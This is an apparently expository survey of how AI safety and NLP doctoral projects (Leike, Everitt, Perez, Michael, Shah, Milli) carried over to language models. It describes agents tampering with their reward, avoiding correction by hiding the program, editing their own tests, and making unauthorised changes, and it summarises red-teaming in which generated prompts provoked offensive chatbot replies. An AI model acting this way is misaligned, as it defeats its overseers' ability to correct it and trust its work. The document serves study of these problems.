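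The last research chapter dealt with multiple agents. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate. Since no computer could simulate AIXI itself, it cannot consider a world that contains another agent like it. With collaborators at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, Leike constructed a class of agents that can reason about each other. Those that use Thompson sampling eventually settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone.

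### Leike's move to experiments

In his thesis, Leike called AIXI "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it was not a blueprint. He noted that neural networks easily outperformed attempts to approximate it, and defended the work by comparing it to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. No computer could run the paper's full algorithm, but later programs used its basic ideas to beat the world champion.

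After about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Leike joined DeepMind, where he worked with Christiano and others on the 2017 experiments with human preferences. DeepMind's Atari-playing system and AlphaGo had convinced him that RL with neural networks was promising. His own methods were theoretical, and the little theory that existed suggested that combining RL with neural networks shouldn't really work. Many smart people had already tried to improve the theory, while anyone could run experiments on the agents.

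In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike called his doctorate "a very good decision" and said Hutter had taught him a lot. But he had come to think that experiments were more valuable in AI safety, and he described a doctorate as a package of useful research skills. The next year he told the Future of Life Institute that AIXI still helped him think about where AI was heading. He said his mistake had been "getting lost in some of the technical details", which mattered for publishing papers but had less to do with real systems.

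Leike changed fields because of deep RL, not language models, and had spent years on learning from human feedback by the time language models arrived. At DeepMind he led a team working on recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the work of more capable ones. He argued that judging is usually easier than doing. For example, he could recognise a backflip without being able to do one.

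The experiments also revealed failures that would have been hard to predict in detail. In the Atari game Hero, players get points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand beside a spider, start shooting and then turn away, because the learned reward was as high for a shot about to hit as for a real hit. The agent could repeat this until it received new human feedback.

Leike later moved to OpenAI. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023), he described a new team that he led there with Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by mid-2027, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. He has since moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

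### Reward tampering, and a diagram of it

Leike's thesis mentions wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward instead of doing its task. Everitt made this kind of problem a main subject of his research. His thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, dates from 2018. In the same year, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classified the ways in which the goals of agents like AIXI can go wrong and suggested a remedy for each.

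In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues developed several ideas from the thesis. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, so it is narrower than reward hacking. The robot that spilled in order to wipe again exploited a badly written reward without changing the reward program.

They analysed the problem with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a circle for a fact about the world and a diamond for a reward, and arrows show what can affect what. Suppose the table-cleaning robot gets its reward from a program on a laptop in the same room. The diagram has a square for the robot's action, one circle for the table, another for the program and a diamond for the reward. Arrows lead from the action to both circles, because the robot can reach the table and the laptop, and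 from both circles to the reward. There are therefore two paths:

$$\text{action} \to \text{table} \to \text{reward}, \qquad \text{action} \to \text{program} \to \text{reward}.$$

The designer wants the robot to use only the path through the table. But if the robot can rewrite the program to award a million points, it may have a reason to do so.

In general, an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. This holds however capable the agent becomes. A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the effect could be zero or not worth the trouble.

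One remedy is to have the robot judge every plan with the program as it is now. A future in which it has rewritten the program and left the table dirty then scores badly. This removes the arrow from the later program to the reward, but a longer path remains:

$$\text{action} \to \text{program} \to \text{later action} \to \text{table} \to \text{reward}.$$

Because the program will control what the robot does tomorrow, a robot that foresees its owner correcting the program has a reason to hide the laptop. The designer can remove this reason too by making the robot plan as if its present program will choose all its future actions.

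Everitt and colleagues compared these designs in a gridworld where the user wants diamonds but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, and can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

| What the agent tries to maximise | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| The reward from whatever function is in force at each step | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
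| The present function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The present function, ignoring that a correction would change its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| What the user really wants, which it has to learn | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that correction and collects diamonds |

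Versions of the last four designs appear in Everitt's thesis, some under other names. The agent that learns what the user wants resembles the robot in Hadfield-Menell's assistance games. The agent's weakness is similar to the one Leike found in AIXI. What it learns depends heavily on its prior and on its assumptions about how the user's feedback relates to their wishes. If those are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

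The conclusions depend on the arrows being drawn correctly. Some of the proofs assume, for instance, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the reward function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Like Skalse's theory, the analysis covers only outer alignment, so Turner's objection about reward applies here too.

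### From incentives to language models

Everitt also joined DeepMind, where by 2019, according to Leike, one of the three technical safety teams was working on a theory of incentives. Everitt and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere extended the diagrams to other questions. In a talk at UCL ELLIS (2022), a machine learning group in London, he argued that causality was a useful framework for reasoning about AI risk in general. The Causal Incentives group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) covered fairness, manipulation and whether people can shut an AI down.

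In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps performing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. For example, a robot that expects a dirty table whenever the kettle is on will fail once someone moves the kettle to another room. The theorem does not depend on how the agent is built, so in principle it can apply to a language model, but only if the model performs well under that range of changes.

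The group's *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* describes an agent as a system that acts as if it is trying to steer the world in some direction. It is not obvious how well this describes a language model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure it. They defined goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

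$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score at full ability} - \text{random score}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability should allow 17 cm, and it gets 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1/2. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

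The researchers estimated each ability separately. Models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. They took many measurements when the whole task was to find one block's height, but every model took significantly fewer when it needed the heights to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

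Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model.

It is not entirely clear what the scores measure. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledged, developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring could be pursuing a different goal quite effectively. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. They ran the tests in spring 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

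Other researchers have also studied goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites Everitt's work on the diagrams and his work on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour is becoming weaker evidence of alignment as models improve, because a model with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves the goal.

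### Why Leike left the theory and Everitt adapted it

Both men went to DeepMind, so their employer doesn't explain the difference. Their methods probably explain part of it. Leike's theorems described particular ideal agents and were of little use for studying a neural network whose failures he could observe directly. Everitt's diagrams require only a list of what can affect what, so the same diagram can represent AIXI, a robot or a language model that can edit the files used to test it.

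Leike and Everitt also emphasised different ways of making AI safe. By 2019 Leike thought that alignment would come from the whole training procedure, and that safety researchers had to be part of the project building advanced AI. He didn't think theory could ensure a good outcome by settling a few decisions about algorithms. Everitt and colleagues wanted designs that would remain safe however capable the agent became. In 2019 there was a good argument for studying such designs on paper, because most RL agents weren't capable of serious tampering. That argument is weaker now that language models write and run code.

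Nothing in Leike's later work on human feedback depends on his theorem about priors, though Hutter's group continued to work on ideal agents. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) is another Canberra thesis on the subject. Leike's research skills carried over to his later work, as did his concern with how to give a machine the right objective. By his own account, the doctorate was worth it mainly for the training.

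Everitt's problem carried over more directly, but there is little evidence that his diagrams influence practice. The journal version of the reward tampering paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues has 50 citations in Scopus, an index of academic publications, which suggests that researchers are interested in it but not that developers use it. The 2025 study of language models makes its main argument without the diagrams. None of this work shows a developer drawing one before training a leading model. An engineer can see without a diagram that a coding agent shouldn't be able to edit its own tests. A diagram is more useful for a path that is easier to miss, such as the one that gives a robot a reason to hide the laptop.

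## Students of natural language processing: problems solved by the models themselves

Doctoral students in natural language processing already studied how computers can handle human language, so they did not have to switch to it when LLMs took over, but many of them lost their topics anyway. A student of summarisation or question answering could find that the new system did the task, whereas the problems studied by students of side effects or assistance games remained open after the field moved to a different kind of system.

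### Five years of work in a month

Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, he said he thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years.

GPT-3's abilities were patchy. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, thought about two-thirds of its commonsense knowledge was good, but GPT-2's had been almost useless, so the models were clearly improving. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, gave GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it had only memorised things. After several attempts, he had to admit he was wrong.

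The change in method mattered as much as the accuracy. A student who wanted a computer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones used to collect thousands of labelled reviews, design a model and train it. With GPT-3, a user could set up a new task in three or four lines of ordinary text. This removed the need for the dataset and the special-purpose model, which might have filled two chapters of a thesis.

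ChatGPT made it obvious to everyone that language models could solve problems researchers were still working on. Competitors often overtake a single project, but Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that ChatGPT overtook entire types of research, leaving some no longer interesting and others no longer practical for academics. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, said that there was nothing intellectual left to do in many of the directions older students had chosen, because you could just apply the language model. Nobody he knew left, but he saw some "quiet quitting", with students delaying their work or becoming cynical. Other students formed support groups.

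Julie Kallini, who began a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, responded by trying to learn the fundamentals of machine learning well. She thought it unwise to specialise only in language-model trends that might not last. That seems sensible, but she was in her second year when she said it, so it is too early to know how well the approach worked.

Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher in Copenhagen, was not worried. She thought people had reason to be upset only if they believed language was "done", and she didn't believe it.

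### Earlier upheavals

In 2005 Franz Och of Google gave a talk on machine translation at an academic workshop. His main slide showed translations improving steadily as the system trained on more text, up to more than a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023), one of whose four co-authors attended the talk, describes doctoral students in the audience contemplating the irrelevance of their unfinished dissertations.

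Google's system used an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. If "a cup of" is usually followed by "tea" in the training text, the model gives "tea" a high probability after those words. Each equal improvement in quality required doubling the training text, so few universities could compete. For example, if going from one billion words to two billion adds one point, adding ten points takes about a trillion words.

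The gap lasted eight years, until 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won the annual competition for translation into English, helped by a much more efficient program for building n-gram models. Neural networks then replaced this approach within about three years, and research on the older systems quickly faded.

Students who had responded to Och's talk by adding grammar or meaning to statistical translation did not benefit from this. Saphra and colleagues say that such work led to no lasting inventions. In 2006, other researchers built a neural language model into a translation system. That approach did much better in the end, but it took almost a decade to catch on. A student who chose it in 2006 would probably have graduated long before then.

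*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeating pattern found in interviews with 26 NLP researchers. After an important paper, people rush to apply the new method to many tasks. Once they have done the obvious ones, they study the method's flaws and look for alternatives. Some interviewees had worked on these quick applications early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects, although the work had low status and competitors could easily do it first.

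They also thought the field had become more concentrated on one method than ever before, with 46.7 percent of the papers in its main archive citing BERT in 2021. Researchers had spent about 20 years improving scores on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), but models now reached the top of most new benchmarks within a few years or even months, so a doctorate could outlast several benchmarks.

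The history is only partly reassuring. Och's system translated text, at first only between Arabic and English, so it did not threaten students working on summarisation, but GPT-3 did many tasks at once. Neither set of interviews also shows how many students gave up. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and acknowledged that they had mostly heard from those who succeeded and stayed.

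### The problems that were supposed to last

Saphra and colleagues used the history of machine translation to identify problems that would still need work however large the models became. Their list included languages with little written text, automatic measures of quality, unreliable human ratings, tests on concrete tasks, and methods suited to future hardware. They also predicted that the gap in computing power between companies and universities would be temporary.

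By 2026 the entries on evaluation look strongest. Saphra and colleagues worried that models had already seen the test questions during training and that the remaining mistakes were getting harder to spot. Both problems persist, and there is now a worse one they didn't list. METR and Anthropic reported that leading models sometimes look for the hidden tests or the answers.

Their warning about human ratings has held up too. People who compare two texts tend to favor fluency over accuracy, and their choices are often inconsistent. Developers can do without human ratings when a program can check the answer, but they still need them when the answer is a report on public policy.

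More researchers now follow the advice about concrete tasks. Translation researchers used to count how many corrections a human translator had to make, which measures usefulness better than a general rating does. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) similarly tests AI agents on paid freelance projects.

Languages with little text are harder to judge. In 2023, machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Better models can learn more from a small amount of text, but when a language has almost none, someone still has to collect it. More text doesn't solve every problem either. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave the example of a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie. Even in a widely spoken language like Hindi, a literal translation would leave most readers in India unsure what the pie is.

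The prediction about computing power has partly come true. Academics can now download and study models that would have been far out of their reach in 2020, but companies still train the strongest ones. The last gap took eight years to close, and GPT-3 is six years old, so this one may still close.

### Julian Michael: from sentence structure to oversight

Julian Michael began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2015 and defended it in August 2022, according to IQ.wiki, so BERT and GPT-3 both appeared while he was working on it. His thesis, Michael (2023), *Building Blocks for Data-Driven Theories of Language Understanding*, is about who does what to whom in a sentence.

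In "Kim broke the window", Kim is the breaker and the window is the thing broken. Linguists have long argued about how many such roles there are, and people who label them by hand often disagree. If labellers agree only 90 percent of the time, nobody can use their dataset to show that a system is more than 90 percent accurate.

Michael worked with a method that uses simple questions and answers instead of technical labels, so people without training in linguistics can do the labeling. For "Kim broke the window", the answer to "Who broke something?" is Kim, and the answer to "What did someone break?" is the window. He and his adviser, Luke Zettlemoyer, trained a neural network to produce many possible questions about each phrase, then grouped the phrases that had similar questions. The window is the grammatical object in "Kim broke the window" and the subject in "The window broke", but "What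 broke?" fits it in both sentences, so the method can give it the same role in both without a linguist having defined that role.

Researchers once expected translation or question-answering systems to need this kind of structure. In *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory*, a summary of the thesis, Michael (2023) acknowledged that deep learning had largely superseded decades of such work. He still thought it too pessimistic to give up on theories of language. A system can work well without anyone understanding how it will behave on new inputs, and he argued that people need that understanding to verify that a very capable system is safe. Language models could help by generating the data for such theories.

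This defence is reasonable, but it depends mostly on work that hasn't been done. A theory that can identify who broke the window is still far from a safety check on a coding agent. Michael wrote that the thesis covered only a small part of the behaviour that matters in AI, and that he didn't yet know how the approach would cope with more complex tasks.

His own interests had been changing for some time. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers dropped a great many projects when BERT came out, and that he didn't find it inherently interesting to beat benchmarks by making models bigger. GPT-3 made him think more about what such systems might do. After his doctorate he went to New York University and worked on scalable oversight. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), he described scalable oversight as the problem of giving an AI good feedback on work that people cannot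 do or check themselves. One proposed solution is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges.

Julian Michael applied the skills from his thesis to alignment, but not its theory of sentence roles. *Julian Michael*, a staff profile from the NYU Center for Data Science, says that he approaches alignment through the design of tasks, data collection and evaluation. His thesis had asked how non-specialists could produce reliable data on a subject that divides experts, a question fairly close to how they could judge a debate between machines. He later led a safety laboratory at Scale AI and now works on safety and alignment at Meta, according to the podcast page for Data Skeptic's *The NLP Community Metasurvey*. He told Quanta Magazine, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now," when it asked him about the future of NLP.

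### Ethan Perez: studying what the models get wrong

Ethan Perez finished his doctorate at New York University in May 2022, three months before Michael's defence. His thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (Perez, 2022), starts from the same difficulty as the work on reward functions. Developers train a language model to predict text from the internet, which is only a substitute for what they want. People write insults and repeat misconceptions, so a model that predicts their writing well will do the same.

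The earliest chapter dates from 2019 and uses BERT. Perez wanted to know whether a model trained to judge answers as people do would still match people's judgments when another program searched for text that raised its confidence. A learned reward has to withstand the same kind of pressure. He trained a judge model on reading tests. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentences from the passage that most increased the judge's confidence in that answer, and people had to answer from those sentences alone.

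On one test with three possible answers to each question, people got 83.8 percent right after reading an average of 2.4 sentences, compared with 93 percent after reading the whole passage, which averaged 12.2 sentences. People chose the answer the program argued for 82.5 percent of the time when it was right and 34.6 percent of the time when it was wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing. These results are encouraging for the use of debate, though school reading tests are an easy place to start.

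Perez had taken the idea from a 2018 paper on debate by the safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. His project was pre-LLM by the definition used for the other doctorates, since he chose the question before GPT-3. But he had already framed it in terms of language models, so he could keep the question and use better models as they arrived.

OpenAI gave him free early access to GPT-3. He found that its accuracy depended heavily on how the user worded a task. He also found that researchers had often used many labelled examples to choose the wording, while reporting that the model needed only a few. When he used only a few examples, standard methods for choosing the wording did little better than picking one at random. Some of the results that were upsetting the rest of NLP were therefore less impressive than they looked.

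Perez's last research chapter came from an internship at DeepMind, where Irving supervised him. People had been testing chatbots by writing difficult questions by hand, which is slow and misses many failures. Perez and his colleagues had one language model write the questions and a chatbot answer them. A third model, a classifier, then flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot was a version of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

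The researchers began by prompting the first model for questions one might ask someone. It generated half a million, and 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot. They then trained the first model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. The rate rose to over 40 percent, but the questions had become repetitive and mostly exploited one weakness. 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty for departing from the first model's original way of writing made the questions more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies.

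This is much like Adam Gleave's attack on game-playing agents. Perez, who thanks Gleave in the thesis, also looked for the causes of the failures. One offensive joke appeared 546 times in the chatbot's training text, so developers could remove it. The same half-million questions drew 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

The method can find only failures that the classifier detects, and Perez warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure. He recommended using the method alongside human testers, which still seems right given later evidence that people found worse failures in language models than automated attacks did. But the method also found phrases that people had missed. Of the 100 most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an earlier collection of conversations by people paid to provoke chatbots.

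An early start on language models helped Perez because each new model gave him both a better tool and more to investigate. The early start wasn't enough by itself, since Callison-Burch's students had also worked on language for years, but on getting computers to do tasks that a better model could do for them. Perez studied when models do things they shouldn't, a question that becomes more important as models become more capable and more people use them. He also had unusual resources, including a grant to hire collaborators and a model that very few students could have used. He later joined Anthropic, where he has studied, among other things, whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer.

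Kyunghyun Cho, one of Perez's advisers, co-wrote the paper on the 2005 upheaval. In his thesis, Perez thanks Cho for teaching him to work on "problems that will still matter".

### Solved and bypassed problems

Work can lose its relevance because someone has solved the problem without it, or because researchers have moved away from the setting in which the problem arose. In the second case, the problem remains unsolved.

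Sorting film reviews by sentiment is close to being a problem that language models solved. Potts, who used to work on sentiment, says that the questions his field once thought central have become peripheral. A better classifier from 2018 may still be correct and well designed, but a user can now sort reviews without it. Chan's bandit was a way to study how to help someone who is still learning what they like. Language models did not solve that problem, but researchers stopped framing it in terms of four arms and 50 rounds.

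A problem that the field bypassed is more likely to return than one that models solved. Assistance games came back with the help of language models, and Skalse's subject became more relevant when developers returned to large-scale RL. In translation, the grammar-based methods did not return, because larger models already provided most of what they offered, while the once-neglected neural approach took over. A solved problem can still return, almost as a new problem, if someone needs the answer under different conditions, such as in a language with very little text.

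It is not always obvious whether a problem has been solved or only bypassed. When Gururaja and colleagues pressed researchers on the word "solved", most fell back on saying that a dataset could be solved, but a problem rarely or never. There is a similar disagreement about safety. When Turner called the vase-breaking robot quaint, he was treating that version of the side-effects problem as largely solved. But he argues in his own thesis that a system can understand a wish without acting on it, and by that argument the field may only have bypassed the problem.

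The problem in Michael's thesis is solved for engineers who want a computer to answer questions about a sentence, because they no longer need a theory of the sentence's roles. Linguists still don't agree on what those roles are.

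## What the projects that lasted had in common

Most of these projects survived the shift to language models only in part, so the table marks each part separately, with extra rows where students in the same case fared differently. A part can be marked "carried over" even if nobody got it from the thesis. A dash means that the main results were not mathematical.

| Project | Problem | Formal result | Method | Skills |
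|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner: side effects and power-seeking | Carried over: researchers test LLM agents for both | Stranded: a reason for concern, no use for prediction | Revived: the AUP penalty, in 2026 | Carried over: steering vectors |
| Hadfield-Menell and Chan: assistance games | Carried over: chatbots have to guess what users want | Revived: the game, as a description of the problem | Stranded: exact solutions can't handle conversation | Carried over: later research on current models |
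| Skalse: theory of reward learning | Carried over: models game their tests | Stranded: mainly theorists use it | Stranded: STARC needs the true reward | Too early to say: thesis from 2025 |
| Hendrycks: robustness | Carried over: jailbreaks | – | Carried over: adversarial training | Carried over: building benchmarks |
| Gleave: adversarial policies | Carried over: anyone can keep attacking a fixed model | Stranded: EPIC, mostly in use on RL | Carried over: training one model to attack another | Carried over: studies of robustness and size |
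| Leike: ideal agents | Stranded: no real system is much like AIXI | Stranded: theorems about priors | Stranded: Thompson sampling over possible worlds | Carried over: by his own account |
| Everitt: incentives | Carried over: coding agents can edit their tests | Stranded: rules for finding incentives in a diagram | Stranded: little sign of the diagrams in practice | Carried over: experiments on LLMs |
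| Michael: sentence structure | Stranded: engineers no longer need the roles | – | Stranded: question-and-answer labels for roles | Carried over: data collection for oversight |
| Perez: undesirable behaviour | Carried over: already about language models | – | Carried over: models that test models | Carried over: safety research at Anthropic |

Seven of the nine problems carried over to large language models, but five of the six formal results did not. Part of this gap arises because the table describes each problem in a few words, which can fit many systems, whereas a theorem comes with all its assumptions. Turner's row would look different if it described his problem only as a robot that breaks vases, an example he now finds quaint.

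The skills column is even weaker evidence. Nearly every entry is the same, which we would expect even if many students' skills had become useless, because those students would probably not be in the table.

### Questions that did not depend on one kind of system

Most of the problems that carried over apply to both earlier systems and language models. In 2018, a student might have studied how a simulated robot could score well without doing what its designer wanted, and the same question now applies to coding agents. Side effects are another good example.

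*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models as office assistants on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with the changes the assistant made. In one task, the user asks the assistant to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the assistant should ask which one to forward.

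Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs. Much of this came from the ambiguous tasks, where the models acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, although they all had instructions to ask when a request was unclear. On the other tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change.

Stopping an agent from changing things that nobody asked it to change is recognisably the problem Turner started with, though the failure here is slightly different. His imaginary AI kicked a credit card under a fridge because it had no reason to care, whereas these agents overstep while trying to help. The test also counts unauthorised changes, which may be harmless.

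But generality can't be the whole explanation. Leike chose ideal agents for their generality, and his row has more stranded entries than most. Michael studied the roles in a sentence, a subject that did not depend on any AI system.

Leike's subject was partly a substitute for a capable agent, and Michael's was partly a substitute for a computer that could handle language, neither of which was available at the time. Once there were working systems, people had less need for the substitutes. The problems that carried over are mostly about what a capable system might do wrong, so they became more pressing when capable systems arrived.

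That distinction fits the table better than generality does, but it might not hold for every problem. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 overstepped in 7.5 percent of runs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 17.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better than Gemini 3 Flash, though Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. If better models keep overstepping less, the problem of side effects may mostly go away without separate work to fix it.

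### Tests on the strongest systems

After Gleave and his colleagues beat the strongest public Go program, nobody could attribute their results to weak opponents. Perez had a similar advantage because he could look for failures in GPT-3 and a version of Gopher when most students could not.

The students whose dissertation topics Callison-Burch tried on GPT-3 had presumably also used the best language systems they could get, but that didn't protect their projects. A method didn't need a strong system to last, either. AUP began in gridworlds, and steering vectors began in a small maze-solving network.

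If a thesis is a warning, testing on a strong system helps a lot because it makes the warning harder to dismiss. Such testing seems to have had less effect on whether anyone could reuse the method. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of money and connections.

### General mathematics

Some of the mathematics applied to language models, such as the Bradley–Terry formula in RLHF, is much older than any of the theses. REVOIR uses nearly the same calculation as the off-switch game. Overman and Bayati could adapt AUP because its penalty is the difference between two scores, which can come from any source.

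But the most general results did not do best. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability and Leike's results on AIXI are both more general than the AUP penalty, and neither helps anyone build or test a current system.

People have mostly reused short formulas. A researcher can put new quantities into a formula and see whether it works, but a theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, and here those often include optimal behaviour or a known reward. So mathematics may be more useful when it is easy to take apart than when it is general. The main reason to doubt this is Skalse's definition of reward hacking, which needs few assumptions and describes what coding models now do, so it could still find practical uses.

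### Changing direction and running experiments

Turner, Leike, Everitt and Michael all moved to different kinds of research but kept working on AI safety. Their freedom to move clearly helped them, but it did less for the projects they left. Other people revived AUP, and most of Turner's and Leike's theorems have not been developed further.

A change of direction can also be a mistake, as it was for the translation students who turned to grammar and meaning after Och's talk. Skalse kept to his subject, and developers returned to large-scale RL before he finished. Most of the students in the table had patient advisers or outside money, so there is almost no comparison group of students who wanted to change direction but couldn't.

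Experience with experiments fits the method column better than any other explanation. The three methods that carried over came from Hendrycks, Gleave and Perez, whose best-known work was all experimental. This is partly to be expected, because an experimental thesis is more likely to contain a method that other people can run. Michael is a counterexample, since his thesis was also experimental but its method still hasn't carried over.

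The experiments could be small. Gleave's first attacks ran on a desktop computer, and Chan learned to make PPO work on a very small problem. Leike did most of his learning after his doctorate. The useful skill may have been finding out why a learning system fails and getting it to work, which a student can practise on a small problem.

### Rohin Shah: what a room reveals about the people who live there

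Three other Berkeley theses can be used to check these explanations, because they were not used to form them. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah (2020) asked what a robot could learn about people's wishes just by looking at a place where they had been living.

Suppose a vase in a busy hallway would survive a year with probability 0.9 if the residents cared about it and 0.1 if they didn't. A robot that starts with even odds that they care and finds the vase intact after a year should be 90 percent sure that they do, even though nobody has told it so. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), an article on a follow-up to this work, gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one still knows not to knock it down, because somebody obviously put a lot of effort into it.

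Inverse RL works from a record of what people did, but Shah's robot sees only the result, so it has to work out what they probably did and what they must have wanted. This requires knowing how the world works, for example that a broken vase is hard to put back together. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in small proof-of-concept environments, and the thesis extended it to settings with too many states to list.

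The inferred reward has what Shah called a "status quo bias". People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so the reward favors keeping everything as it is, and a robot following it may leave even the dirty dishes where they are. Shah therefore combined the evidence from the room with other information about what people want, using the same kind of model as an assistance game.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah said that RL researchers usually accepted that his work was competent but asked why it mattered. He didn't think this was entirely unfair, since the work involved none of the puzzles they usually worked on. The host, who had seen Shah's poster at a conference in 2018, said that coming round to the work had taken about three and a half years.

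The problem is now common for language-model agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to delete files to free as much disk space as possible. The agent should infer that it must keep the important files.

Shah's robot had knowledge of physics but none of people, whereas a language model can draw on knowledge of human behaviour. *PREDICT* (2024) uses this knowledge to infer a user's unstated preferences from their actions and put them into words. Such work shows little sign of Shah's algorithm, so the problem he studied carried over to language models but his method apparently did not.

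Shah also changed direction during his doctorate. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he started in 2014 on program synthesis, getting computers to write programs. He joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. By December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he was head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind.

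### Smitha Milli: one formula for many kinds of feedback

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proposed a framework called reward-rational choice. It treats almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which corresponds to something the robot might do. If $r(c)$ is the reward from the behaviour that goes with option $c$, the person chooses it with probability

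$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good ones. With two video clips and $\beta = 1$, this is the formula Christiano and colleagues used.

It also covers less obvious cases. Someone who switches a robot off is choosing between that and doing nothing. Suppose stopping is worth 0 and $\beta$ is 1. If the robot's plan is worth −2, the person presses the switch with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. If the plan is worth 2, the probability is about 0.12. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two values should assign 88 percent probability to its plan being bad after someone presses the switch. Shah's evidence from the state of a room fits the same framework.

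In one experiment, demonstrations were the best feedback when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Language model developers also usually train on examples first and then on comparisons, though they could easily have found that order on their own.

The largest test in the thesis used data from millions of Twitter users. It is hard to model every click on Twitter as a rational choice, so Milli relied on one clear signal, a click on "See less often", instead of applying the formula. Milli assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value, then used a statistical model to estimate what other behaviour meant.

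At first the results made little sense. The model started with a 0.5 probability that a notification was valuable, and a click on the notification lowered this to 0.316. This happened because people often clicked on a notification before deciding they wanted fewer like it. Once the model accounted for this, a click raised the probability to 0.652, and marking the tweet as a favourite raised it to 0.949.

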